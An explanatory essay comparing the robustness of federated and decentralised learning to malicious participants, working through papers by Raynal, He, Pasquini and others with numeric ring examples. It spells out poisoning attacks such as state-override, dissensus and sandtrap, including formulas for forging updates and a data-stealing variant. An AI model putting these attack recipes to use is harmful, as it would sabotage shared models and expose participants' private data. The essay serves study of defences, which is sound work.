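# Is decentralised learning inherently less robust to malicious participants than federated learning?

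## What happens in a training round with a server and in one without?

In both federated and decentralised learning, many participants, such as hospitals, phones or sensors, train a machine-learning model together while keeping their own data. Each participant trains on the data it holds and passes on only the resulting changes to the model. In federated learning, the participants, called clients, send these changes to a central server, which combines them and sends one shared model back. Decentralised learning has no server, so each participant, called a peer, exchanges models directly with some of the others and combines them itself.

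Malicious participants can sabotage both designs because nobody can inspect the private data behind an update. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) argues that peers in decentralised learning are always less well protected than clients in federated learning. Whether that is right depends on what each design computes in a round and on what "robust" means.

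### A round with a server

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind data on phones, such as photos and typed messages, that is too private or too bulky to upload. A model in this setting is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, which is the model's error on examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

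At the start of round t the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters w_t. Each client k makes several passes over its own data, arrives at its own version of the parameters, and sends that version back. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here n_k is the number of examples that client k holds, and n is the total over the clients in the round. If every client takes one gradient step on all its data, averaging their parameters gives the same result as one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. More computation on each client reduces communication, and McMahan's team needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds that way. In either case, the next round starts from a single set of parameters.

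### A round without one

The early case for dropping the server was about speed and had little to do with security. A server must exchange data with every machine at once, which congests slow networks. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that machines that communicate only with their neighbours can avoid this congestion and train up to ten times faster when bandwidth is low or delays are long.

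The round has the same stages as before, and Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, describe both designs with one loop: local training, communication, aggregation. Each peer takes a gradient step on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours, and averages what it receives with what it has. The graph of who exchanges updates with whom is the topology. If x_j^{t+1/2} stands for peer j's model after local training, then peer i ends the round with

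$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j^{t+1/2}$$

The mixing weight W_ij measures how much peer j can affect peer i in one round, and it is zero when the two are not neighbours. These weights form the mixing matrix W, which the usual theory takes to be symmetric, with every row summing to one. The columns then also sum to one, so mixing changes the individual models but not their average. Repeating the mixing step without training in between is called gossip averaging, and on a connected network it brings every peer to the average of the starting values.

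Participants can take longer to reach the average without a server. If five participants, A to E, hold the numbers 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 in place of models, a server that weights them equally returns 6 to everyone after one round. In a ring, each participant gives a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours. (Lian and colleagues analysed this weight matrix.) A's neighbours are E and B, so A moves to (12 + 0 + 3)/3 = 5 in the first round.

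| Gossip round | A | B | C | D | E | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.67 | 6 | 7.33 | 7 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 5.56 | 5.22 | 6 | 6.78 | 6.44 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 5.74 | 5.59 | 6 | 6.41 | 6.26 | 0.81 |

Each row averages 6, but after four rounds only C has that value. The gap then roughly halves each round and is about 0.02 after ten. If all five were neighbours of one another, with weights of one fifth, they would all reach 6 in a single round, but every pair would have to exchange messages.

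In real training, each peer also takes a step on its own data between mixings, so the models drift apart again. Lian and colleagues proved that the models of honest peers still converge to one another, with their average squared distance from the common mean over K rounds shrinking in proportion to 1/K. Until then, each peer has a different model. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) point out in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that a server can remove the differences between participants in one step, whereas peers may need several, and each extra step with malicious neighbours can add some bias.

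### The malicious participant

Researchers in this field call a malicious participant Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave arbitrarily, whether because of an attacker, a software bug or corrupted data. The standard threat model is deliberately pessimistic. For training with a server, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that malicious participants may send arbitrary messages, know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and collude. For training without a server, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) assumes that they also know every honest participant's data and model, but cannot change an honest peer's state or tamper with messages between two honest peers.

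The comparison also assumes that the honest peers on a network remain connected once the malicious ones are removed, since otherwise some could reach each other only through an attacker. In federated learning, it assumes that the server is honest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) state this assumption in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Raynal and Troncoso exclude malicious servers because clients accept the server's model unchecked, so a malicious server could already do anything. The assumption strongly favours federated learning, because a question about robustness to participants leaves out the one party whose corruption would ruin every client's model at once.

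With plain averaging, one attacker can corrupt the result in either design. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single participant can force any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights to equal any vector. Suppose E is malicious and wants the server's result to be 1,000. The honest numbers add up to 18, so E sends 5 × 1,000 − 18 = 4,982, and the average is exactly 1,000. On the ring, E can send its neighbours 2,997. A then moves to (2,997 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1,000 and D to 1,004. The attack doesn't affect B and C in that round, but in the next they average with A and D and jump above 330. It therefore takes two rounds to reach everyone on the ring, compared with one through the server.

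### Rules that limit one update's effect

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of a minority of bad updates. One of the simplest is the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which sorts the received values for each parameter separately, discards a fixed share at both ends, and averages the rest. If the values are 0, 3, 6, 9 and E's 4,982, the rule drops the 0 and the 4,982 and returns 6. The honest average is 4.5, so E has still moved the result by 1.5, and the rule has discarded an honest participant's value. But E can't move the result any further, because it stays between 3 and 6 whatever number E sends.

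Distance clipping keeps every update and shortens those that lie too far from a reference point. For a difference z and a radius τ,

$$\text{CLIP}(z,\tau) = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\right) z$$

so a short difference passes unchanged and a long one keeps its direction but shrinks to length τ. In the version for peers by He and colleagues, the reference point is the peer's own model. Take τ = 4 and let A hold 0 while B sends 3 and E sends 2,997. B's difference survives and E's shrinks to 4, so A moves to (0 + 3 + 4)/3 = 2.33 instead of 1,000.

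A server has no training data and therefore no model of its own to trust, which puts it at a disadvantage to a peer in this respect. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) has the server use the previous round's aggregate as the centre. If that was 5, the server clips the differences between 5 and the values 0, 3, 6, 9 and 4,982 to −4, −2, 1, 4 and 4, then adds their average to 5 to get 5.6. The rule again clips an honest outlier, A, whose true difference was −5. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) notes the same asymmetry for another rule, under which honest peers can use their own vectors as pivots but a server has no vector it can rely on.

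Whatever the radius, clipping lets in malicious shifts up to that size. A radius of 4 lets in B's useful 3, but also any malicious shift of up to 4. Raynal and Troncoso argue that this problem applies to distance-based rules in general, because a rule that allows participants to learn from one another must also allow manipulation of about the same size.

### Three measures of robustness

The breakdown point is how many participants can be malicious before no useful guarantee holds. With a server, no algorithm can give a useful guarantee when half the clients are malicious, because the two halves can report equally plausible data and the server cannot tell which half is honest. A particular rule may fail with fewer attackers. For example, the trimmed mean above discards only the highest and lowest values, so if two attackers both send 5,000, one of those values stays in the average.

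Differences between honest participants can lower the limit itself. Data heterogeneity is the extent of those differences, and it is the normal condition: one person's phone holds one person's photos and messages. Theorists measure it by the spread of the honest participants' gradients,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2$$

where H is the set of honest participants, L_i is the loss on participant i's data at parameters θ, and L_H is the average of those losses. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the spread grow with the overall gradient, up to G² + B²‖∇L_H(θ)‖², since a fixed bound fails even for ordinary least-squares regression. They proved that the breakdown point then falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²). With B = 1 it is one third.

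In a network without a server, as He and colleagues point out, the attackers' share of the mixing weight around each honest peer matters instead of their share of all participants. In the ring, E is one of five participants but supplies a third of what A and D each average.

Below the breakdown point, attackers can still do harm, and the error floor measures how much of it remains however long training runs. Allouah and colleagues, in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a bound for a server that makes the floor visible. If f of n clients are malicious, then after T rounds of gradient descent with a robust rule,

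$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(L_H(\theta_0) - L^*)}{T}$$

The left side is zero when a small step can no longer improve the final model θ̂. On the right, κ describes the quality of the aggregation rule, L bounds how quickly gradients can change, and the bracket is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. More rounds shrink the second term but don't change the first. A better rule helps only up to a point, because no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G².

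This happens because an honest outlier and an attacker can look alike. If the four honest numbers had been 4, 4, 5 and 5, their average would still be 4.5, but E could shift the trimmed mean by only 0.17 instead of 1.5. Random sampling of training examples also makes honest updates differ, even when everyone's data come from the same source. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that adding participants does not eliminate the resulting error in a single aggregation if the malicious share stays the same. In a network of peers, the minimum error also depends on how well connected the honest peers are, as measured by algebraic connectivity.

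The harm to the worst-off participant needs to be measured separately only when there is no server. Clients all receive the same model, so they are all equally far from the honest optimum, whereas peers may end up at different distances from it. For example, when peers on the ring use the trimmed mean, each one has three numbers, drops the largest and the smallest, and keeps the middle one. If E sends 1,000 in every round, A, B, C and D reach 3, 3, 6 and 9 after one round and stay there. A, B and C are then 1.5 away from the honest average of 4.5, and D is 4.5 away. With a server and the same rule, all four would be 1.5 away.

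If E is honest and starts at 12, the values in the ring still stop changing, at 3, 3, 6, 9 and 9. D's poor result therefore comes from using this rule in so sparse a network, not from E. For related reasons, He and colleagues object to trimmed means among peers, because the method needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood and dense connections between honest peers.

Published guarantees differ in whether they would reflect a case like D's. Gaucher and colleagues define robustness by the average squared distance of honest peers from the target. If 99 honest peers are on target and one is off by 10, the average squared distance is only 1. Raynal and colleagues instead call decentralised training "only as robust as its least protected user". *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) gives a guarantee of this stricter kind: with a method named BALANCE, every honest peer's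 final model ends up near the optimum. The proof assumes that all honest peers draw their data from the same distribution, which removes much of the heterogeneity that makes an attacker hard to recognise.

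## Why might a malicious peer have more power than a malicious client?

Raynal and colleagues argue that decentralised learning is less robust than federated learning, although before 2023 its advocates had often described it as the more robust design. They say that removing the server lets a malicious participant carry more weight in a victim's average, target a single victim, send different updates to different neighbours, and see other participants' individual updates. These advantages depend on different features of the network, so a change that reduces one can increase another.

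### The four advantages

A server that averages n updates equally gives each client a weight of 1/n in everyone's next model. Peer i averages only over N_i, the set containing itself and its neighbours, so each member has a weight of 1/|N_i| in its next model. Networks are usually sparse to save communication, so |N_i| is much smaller than n. Among a hundred participants, a malicious client supplies 1% of the average, while a malicious peer on a ring supplies a third of each neighbour's average. These weights measure influence only if update size is limited, since one unlimited update can move a plain average anywhere. Raynal and colleagues assume such a limit, which a server can enforce even when encryption hides the individual updates from it.

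A malicious peer can target a single neighbour, preferably a poorly connected one, whereas a malicious client can't damage the model for only one client because all clients share it. The sandtrap attack, for example, cuts a chosen peer off from what the others have learned. A malicious client can still target a kind of data. If it trains the shared model to misclassify sevens, the clients who need to recognise sevens are harmed most.

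A client also sends only one update per round, to the server. A malicious peer with five neighbours can send each of them a different update, and the basic protocol gives the neighbours no way to compare what they receive.

Finally, a client sees only the combined model, whereas a peer sees every update its neighbours send. Some protocols let peers choose their neighbours, so an attacker may be able to connect to everyone. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2023) show in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that an attacker who receives everything its victim receives can work out the victim's current model, and from that the gradient, which is as much as a federated server can learn. Knowing what the victim's neighbours sent also lets the attacker cancel their updates and put a model of its choice in their place, which is called a state-override attack.

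The standard threat model removes this last advantage by assuming that every attacker, client or peer, sees all messages. Raynal and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and compare what clients and peers can see in practice. Even then, whether a peer has the advantage depends on the protocol. The survey *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) contrasts the results of Pasquini and colleagues, who study protocols in which peers exchange whole models and average them, with work by Yu and colleagues on protocols that treat training as one joint optimisation problem. Peers in the latter protocols exchange partly masked gradients and may reveal less than clients do.

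For nine participants, one of them malicious, the advantages compare as follows under equal weights:

| | Client | Peer on a ring | Peer on a complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in each recipient's average | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Honest participants reached in one round | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Different updates it can send in one round | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Honest updates it sees individually | 0 | 2 | 8 |

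With more links, an attacker has less weight but sees more updates and can send different updates to more neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues describe a similar conflict for privacy, where each update reveals more about its sender's own data in a sparse network, but an attacker sees more updates to combine in a dense one. On a ring of four or more peers, an attacker with only its own view can't compute the exact update that would cancel what a neighbour receives, because it can't see what that neighbour's other neighbour sends.

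### From more options to "always"

The argument that decentralised learning is always less robust starts with the complete network, where every pair of participants has a direct link. There |N_i| equals n, so a malicious peer's weight falls to its lowest value, 1/n. On weight alone, decentralised learning can therefore at best match federated learning. Raynal and colleagues argue that it is still less robust, because a peer can carry out any attack available to a client and can also send inconsistent updates, which a client can't do. They conclude that this holds however the peers are connected and whether or not they use robust aggregation.

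The second step is a simulation argument: the peer imitates the client by sending every neighbour the update that the client would have sent to the server. If A_client and A_peer are the sets of attacks open to each, and the first set lies inside the second, then

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{peer}}} \text{harm}(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{client}}} \text{harm}(a)$$

This shows only that a malicious peer can do at least as much harm as a malicious client. The worst case is worse only if one of the peer's extra options does more damage than anything a client could already do. The argument also holds only if the two designs respond to the same updates in the same way, which is true of a complete network but not of a sparse one.

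A complete network also requires many more messages than a server does. Nine participants exchange 72 messages per round instead of 18 with a server, and a thousand exchange 999,000 instead of 2,000. Even so, according to *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), existing robust methods for peers generally depend on complete or dense networks, and their communication grows with the square of the number of participants.

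### Two experiments with plain averaging

Raynal and colleagues tested the effects of weight and inconsistent updates separately. Both experiments used plain averaging, with eight honest users and one malicious user. The task was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which they divided by class so that users held different digits.

To test weight, they started with a ring, then added links until each honest user had four honest neighbours, and finally connected all the honest users to one another. The malicious user tried to push its neighbours' models apart, using the "dissensus" attack of He and colleagues. The measure was the consensus distance, the squared distance between a user's model and the honest average:

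$$C_i = \left\|\theta_i - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j \in H}\theta_j\right\|^2$$

The consensus distance was largest on the ring and smallest when every honest user was connected to every other. This supports the claim that sparse networks are more vulnerable than dense ones, but we can't use it to compare either with federated learning, where clients share one model and the distance is always zero. A ring also leaves participants' models further apart when nobody attacks.

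Raynal and colleagues kept the attacker's number of neighbours constant to isolate the effect of connectivity. But honest users who gain links give less weight to each neighbour, including the attacker. If the honest users all link to each other while the attacker keeps its two neighbours from the ring, its weight in each neighbour's average falls from 1/3 to 1/9, and its total weight over honest users falls from 2/3 to 2/9. The honest users therefore both mix better and face a weaker attacker. If the attacker also had links to everyone, its total weight would be 8/9.

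*DART* (2024) reports a separate comparison that includes a server, using ten participants over ten rounds, with data spread evenly among them. In one test, the malicious participants trained on randomly relabelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the others used plain averaging. The table gives the honest participants' average F1 score, a measure of classification quality.

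| Malicious participants | Server | Complete network | Ring | Star of peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 69.2% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 62.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 67.8% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 1.7% |

The complete network did slightly better than the server here, probably by chance. These attackers sent the same update to every neighbour, which makes averaging on a complete network the same calculation as averaging at a server. The difference of roughly three to four points therefore indicates how much such scores vary for other reasons. The ring's deficit is larger, but the attack may not explain all of it, because ten rounds give updates little time to spread around a ring.

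To test inconsistency, Raynal and colleagues compared a server with a complete network, so that the attacker had a weight of 1/9 in both. They designed a simple "noisy attack" in which the attacker returns what it receives with a little noise added. In the decentralised version it sends user i a noisy copy of that user's own update:

$$\theta_{b \to i} = (1-\epsilon)\,\theta_i + \epsilon z$$

Here ε was 0.05, and z was a random vector with entries between 0 and 0.01. In the federated version the attacker could send only one update, so it used the average of all honest updates in place of θ_i. Accuracy was lower on the complete network than with the server. Raynal and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to inconsistent updates, since the two set-ups otherwise compute the same thing.

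That attribution looks right, but the noise has little to do with it. Let m be the average honest update and d_i the difference between user i's update and m. After plain averaging, the server's model and peer i's model are

$$\text{server:}\quad \left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{9}\right)m + \tfrac{\epsilon}{9}z$$

$$\text{peer } i\text{:}\quad \left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{9}\right)m + \tfrac{1-\epsilon}{9}\,d_i + \tfrac{\epsilon}{9}z$$

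With ε at 0.05, the noise changes each parameter by less than 0.0001, and the factor in front of m shrinks the average by about 0.6% in both designs. The only other term is d_i, each peer's difference from the average. Each peer keeps about 10.6% of this difference because the attacker has nearly doubled the weight that the peer gives to its own update. When users hold different digits, this pulls each model back towards its owner's digits. If every peer had similar data, d_i and its effect would be small.

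Raynal and colleagues call this a toy attack and did not optimise it for either design. A malicious client could do far more damage, since a single update of unlimited size can move a plain average to any value. Plain averaging therefore has a breakdown point of zero in both designs. The experiment shows that inconsistency can make a particular weak attack more harmful, but not which design is more robust in the worst case.

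### When both designs use robust aggregation

In an appendix, Raynal and colleagues repeated the noisy attack with two robust rules, RFA, which takes the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), and the clipping rule of He and colleagues. On the complete network, the attack no longer worked. Accuracy stayed above 75%, and the results were "extremely close" to those with a server. On a ring, users ended up with inaccurate models under both rules.

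The paper claims that decentralised learning can't be more robust than federated learning, and also that it is always less robust. The appendix fits the first, weaker claim but is some evidence against the second. When a rule limited each update, letting the attacker send inconsistent updates made almost no difference on the complete network, though it had made a visible difference under plain averaging. This was only one mild attack, and a stronger inconsistent attack might still make a difference.

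The clipping result also depends on an "ideal" radius calculated from the honest users' updates, which in practice would require knowing who is honest. The failure on the ring is hard to interpret because a robust rule can stop peers on a sparse network from learning together even when everyone is honest, as the trimmed mean did in the five-person ring. The comparison has no attack-free run, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the attack.

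*DART* reports a large gap between the two designs in one case. With the trimmed mean and one participant in ten training on relabelled CIFAR-10 images, the F1 score was 60.6% with a server and 1.8% on a complete network. On another dataset, the complete network scored higher, at 84.7% compared with 81.3% with a server. The same rule applied to the same ten updates should give the same model, so the 1.8% score more likely comes from the software or its settings than from the absence of a server.

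Raynal and colleagues expect better robust rules to leave the comparison unchanged, because a server receives every update and can run any rule designed for peers. This argument is largely convincing for rules that use only the updates. A server could even clip the updates around each client's own model, but it would then have to return a different model to each client instead of one shared model.

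Some rules, however, use the peer's private data, which a server doesn't have. A peer can test incoming updates on its own examples and reject those that make the model worse. This check isn't very reliable. When Raynal and Troncoso later tested two such filters on MNIST, a peer with a tenth of the training data, evenly drawn, accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates with one filter and 36.9% with the other. All the participants in that test were honest, so an attacker who designed updates to pass the filter would probably get more of them accepted.

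### Larger influence or more concentrated influence?

The comparison of 1/|N_i| with 1/n counts the attacker's weight in one recipient's average and ignores the number of recipients. In the usual theory, which Raynal and colleagues also adopt, the columns of the mixing matrix sum to one. For an attacker b, that means

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ib} = 1$$

A client's weights also add up to one, since it has a weight of 1/n in each of the n users' models. Measured this way, a peer has no more total influence than a client, but the peer's influence is concentrated on fewer participants.

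Suppose nine participants all hold 0, and one of them is malicious and sends 9. With a server, everyone moves to 1. On a ring, the attacker's two neighbours move to 3, the other six honest peers stay at 0, and the attacker also moves to 3 if it follows the protocol. All nine models together move by 9 in both designs, but the eight honest participants' models move by a total of 8 with a server and 6 on the ring. Further rounds spread the change around the ring until all nine participants are at 1, as they were after one round with the server.

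An attacker who sends 9 in every round will eventually bring everyone to 9 in either design if the honest participants average without training. With a server, their distance from 9 shrinks by 11% per round. On the ring, it eventually shrinks by only 4% per round, because the attacker acts directly on two peers and the rest change only as those two pass the effect on. Sparse links therefore slow an attacker who wants to move the whole network, even though they give that attacker more weight over its neighbours.

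The total can exceed one if peers use a poor weighting rule. Equal averaging gives columns that sum to one only when everyone has the same number of neighbours. If the attacker on the nine-person ring also links to the other six honest peers, each of those six averages four updates: its own, two from honest neighbours and one from the attacker. The attacker then has a weight of 1/4 in these six averages and still has 1/3 in those of its two original neighbours, or about 2.17 in total. A common remedy is to give the link between i and j a weight of 1/max(|N_i|, |N_j|) and assign each peer's remaining weight to its own update. This cuts the attacker's weight to 1/9 per peer and its total over honest peers to 8/9, the same as a client's. However, honest peers must be able to check how many neighbours the attacker has, because it would gain weight by reporting fewer.

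The concentration of attackers still matters, because a robust rule can use only the updates that reach it. A good rule at the server can withstand two attackers among nine clients. On a ring, the same two attackers could both be neighbours of one peer and supply two of the three values it sees, including its own. *DART* gives this as the reason that defences designed for a server work less well on sparse networks. If three of ten participants on a ring are malicious and their positions are random, each honest peer has a 1 in 12 chance that both its neighbours are malicious. The theory usually excludes such cases by assuming that honest peers remain connected to one another, but they may occur in a real network.

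The worst-affected honest participant also fares worse without a server. In the example with nine participants, the largest honest shift after one round was 3 on the ring and 1 with a server. An average over all participants can also reflect this if it squares the distances, as Gaucher and colleagues do. The honest participants' squared shifts add up to 18 on the ring and 8 with the server, although the unsquared total is smaller on the ring. Near a good model, the loss typically grows with roughly the square of the distance from it, so the total loss can be higher when the errors are concentrated in fewer participants.

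The damage a large weight does depends on what the participant sends. Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, studied participants with bad data rather than deliberately harmful updates. They connected fifty peers in a network with a few well-connected hubs, where most peers had only one link. They altered 90% of the images of nines to look like fours, kept the label "nine", and gave all of these images to the most connected peer. Peers weighted updates by the amount of data behind them, so this hub had a weight of about 85% in the average of any peer linked only to it, compared with about 11% in the average of all fifty peers.

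The results were much closer than you might expect from those weights. Without corruption, the F1 score was 0.986 for fours and 0.976 for nines in both designs. With corruption, the scores fell to 0.927 and 0.886 for peers, and only to 0.952 and 0.929 with a server. Both designs did much worse when Sabella and colleagues spread the same amount of corruption over the 45 best-connected participants. The score for fours was then 0.640 for peers and 0.666 with a server, a difference within the margin of error. But in all these tests the corrupted participants trained honestly on bad data. An attacker who chose each update to exploit a weight of 85% could do far more damage.

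### Can a peer copy every attack by a client?

A malicious peer on a complete network can carry out any attack that a malicious client can, if honest peers use the same aggregation rule as the server. The attacker sends every peer the update that a client would have sent to the server, and each honest peer computes what the server would have computed.

A malicious client can't copy a peer's attacks that treat neighbours differently, but it can sometimes approximate those that rely on seeing other participants' updates. To override a plain average, an attacker needs only the sum of the other updates, which a client can estimate from the previous round's shared model. Raynal and Troncoso note that the state-override attack works almost as well with updates from earlier rounds as with current ones. They also tested it against a server using Multi-Krum, a robust rule that averages only the updates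 closest to the others. With two attackers among twenty participants whose data differed, the attack brought the shared model close to the attackers' target.

On a sparse network, it is harder for a peer to have the same effect as a client. A client's update reaches everyone in the same round with the same weight, while a peer's update reaches peers who aren't its neighbours only through other participants, who mix it with their own updates. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of a chain in which an update travels four steps. The peers along it average three, three, three and two models, so the update arrives with a weight of 1/(3 × 3 × 3 × 2), or 1/54. An update from a direct neighbour of the same recipient has a weight of 1/2. Honest training along the way can weaken the effect further. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a chosen input, tend to fade with distance.

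*DMPA* (2025), which proposes an attack designed for peers, also argues that the topology of decentralised networks prevents attacks on federated learning from transferring directly. It still considers decentralised learning more susceptible to attack, and reports that an attack adapted to the network does more damage and has more potential to spread.

Suppose an attacker behaves honestly until the last round of training and then sends an update that overrides a plain average. In federated learning with eight honest clients, a malicious client ruins the model they all keep. On a ring with eight honest peers, a malicious peer ruins the models of its two neighbours. The worst-off participant does equally badly in both designs, but the other six peers on the ring keep a good model because training ends before the attack reaches them. To reach all eight, the malicious peer must start at least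 three rounds earlier, which gives the honest peers time to notice.

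## What attacks does direct exchange between peers make possible?

An attacker can wait until the last round to ruin a model only because plain averaging doesn't limit the size of updates. ClippedGossip, an algorithm by He and colleagues, prevents this by clipping updates around each peer's own model. Researchers have since tested ClippedGossip against four attacks designed for peer networks. Dissensus keeps peers from agreeing, state-override replaces their models with one the attacker chooses, sandtrap isolates a single victim, and Spectral Heterogeneity splits the network in two.

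### Clipping around a peer's own model

After local training, peer i holds a model x_i and receives a model x_j from each neighbour. ClippedGossip, which He and colleagues first named self-centred clipping, then computes

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j W_{ij}\left(x_i + \text{CLIP}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i)\right)$$

CLIP shortens any difference longer than the radius τ_i to length τ_i, so malicious neighbours with total weight δ_i around peer i can move that peer's model by at most δ_iτ_i in a round.

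Other robust rules discard outliers, which can be useful updates. An experiment by He and colleagues showed this without any attackers, using two groups of ten peers joined by a single link. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean, the geometric median and the Mozi filter, the first group reached only about 50% accuracy, because each rule rejected the one update that carried information about the other digits. ClippedGossip did about as well as plain averaging.

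The difficulty is choosing the radius. A small one slows learning from honest neighbours, and a large one gives attackers more room. The analysis by He and colleagues balances the two errors. If V_i is the weighted sum of squared distances to honest neighbours, clipping those neighbours costs at most V_i/τ_i, while attackers can add at most δ_iτ_i. The sum of the two is smallest at

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{V_i}{\delta_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2}$$

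This is the ideal radius, and no peer can compute it without knowing which of its neighbours are honest. For practical use, He and colleagues recommend a radius based on the nearest neighbours:

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j \in S_i} W_{ij}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2}$$

Here S_i contains the neighbours closest to peer i, up to a total weight of 1 − δ_max, where δ_max is the largest malicious weight around any honest peer. The peer must still estimate δ_max but doesn't have to identify the attackers. An attacker can get into S_i by sending a model close to the peer's own, but that only makes the radius smaller. Gaucher and colleagues note that no theory supports this practical rule, since the published guarantee relies on the ideal radius.

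A fixed clipping radius is simpler still. He and colleagues tried five values between 0.1 and 10 against three attacks, and accuracy changed little. But Gaucher and colleagues note, without proof, that clipping with a fixed radius can't satisfy their definition of a robust rule, which requires the squared error to stay below a fixed multiple of V_i. When all honest neighbours agree with peer i, V_i is zero, so the definition requires attackers to have no effect. With a fixed radius, they can still move the peer by δ_iτ_i.

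The five-person ring shows the difference between the ideal radius and a fixed one. Suppose A, B, C and D hold 0, 3, 6 and 9, do no training, and mix repeatedly while E sends 1,000 to its neighbours A and D. A's ideal radius is 3, its distance from B, so A first moves to (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2. The radius shrinks as A and B get closer, and all four peers end up at 9, D's starting value. That is a poor result, since their average was 4.5, but an honest peer did hold that value. A fixed radius only limits how fast an attacker can move the peers. With a fixed radius of 4, the honest average rises by two thirds of a unit every round, and the peers reach 1,000 after about 1,500 rounds.

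### Keeping peers apart

The next table shows what E could send on the same ring if the peers used plain averaging. A starts at 0 and D at 9. B and C, which have no link to E, stay at 3 and 6 in this round.

| Attack | E sends A | E sends D | A moves to | D moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissensus, strength 1 | −3 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| State-override, target 1,000 | 2,997 | 2,985 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
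| Sandtrap against A | −3 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Spectral Heterogeneity, scale 1 | −4.37 | 13.37 | −0.46 | 9.46 |

Dissensus, which He and colleagues devised to test their own defence, cancels the pull of honest neighbours. The attacker b sends peer i

$$x_{b \to i} = x_i - \epsilon\,\frac{\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} W_{ik}(x_k - x_i)}{\delta_i}$$

The sum is the pull of i's honest neighbours, and dividing by δ_i compensates for the attacker's limited weight. At a strength ε of 1, the attacker's pull cancels that of the honest neighbours, and peer i keeps its own model as if it had no neighbours. On the ring, all four honest peers stay at 0, 3, 6 and 9 for as long as the attack continues. A higher strength drives A and B further apart. The forged model is harder to detect at a lower strength because it is closer to the victim's own model.

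Clipping with the ideal radius doesn't stop this attack on the ring, because A's radius is 3 and E's −3 is as far from A as B's honest 3, so clipping leaves it unchanged. On a complete network of the same five participants, E would have to send A −18 to cancel the values from A's three honest neighbours. A's ideal radius would be 11.2, so clipping would shorten the forged difference and let A move to 1.36.

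Dissensus depends on inconsistent updates and doesn't need a sparse network. With ε = 1, each honest peer keeps its own model even on a complete network, so the peers never agree. He and colleagues also state that plain averaging reaches the correct consensus on a complete network despite the attack, but their proof shows only that the attacker's changes cancel out when summed over all honest peers, which keeps the average of their models correct.

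In one experiment, He and colleagues placed up to three Dissensus attackers among eleven honest peers in two weakly linked groups. Accuracy under ClippedGossip fell as the attackers' weight grew. With three attackers, the average of all honest models was less accurate than the average of the honest models in either group, which suggests that the groups had settled on different solutions.

ClippedGossip did much better in another test, on a ring of five honest peers with eleven attackers attached. One honest peer had three malicious neighbours and only two honest ones. The trimmed mean and geometric median failed, but ClippedGossip with a clipping radius of 0.1 still worked. However, the five honest peers had similar data, so each could learn the task largely alone and lost little by nearly ignoring its neighbours.

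### Replacing a model and isolating a victim

State-override uses the attacker's knowledge of everything that enters a victim's average. If the attacker wants peer i to hold the model x*, it sends

$$x_{b \to i} = \frac{x^* - \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,x_j}{W_{ib}}$$

where the sum includes peer i's own model. Plain averaging then gives

$$\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,x_j + W_{ib}\,x_{b \to i} = x^*$$

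The honest contributions cancel out, whatever their values. Neighbours average different sets of models, so the attacker must calculate a different update for each neighbour. In the earlier example, E sent 2,997 to both neighbours, and D overshot the target by 4. E can correct this by sending D 2,985 instead.

Pasquini and colleagues first used this attack to steal data. They overwrote a victim's model with parameters that made its next gradient reveal the victim's training images, then reconstructed the images from the update the victim sent one round later. Raynal and colleagues then used the same method to sabotage training.

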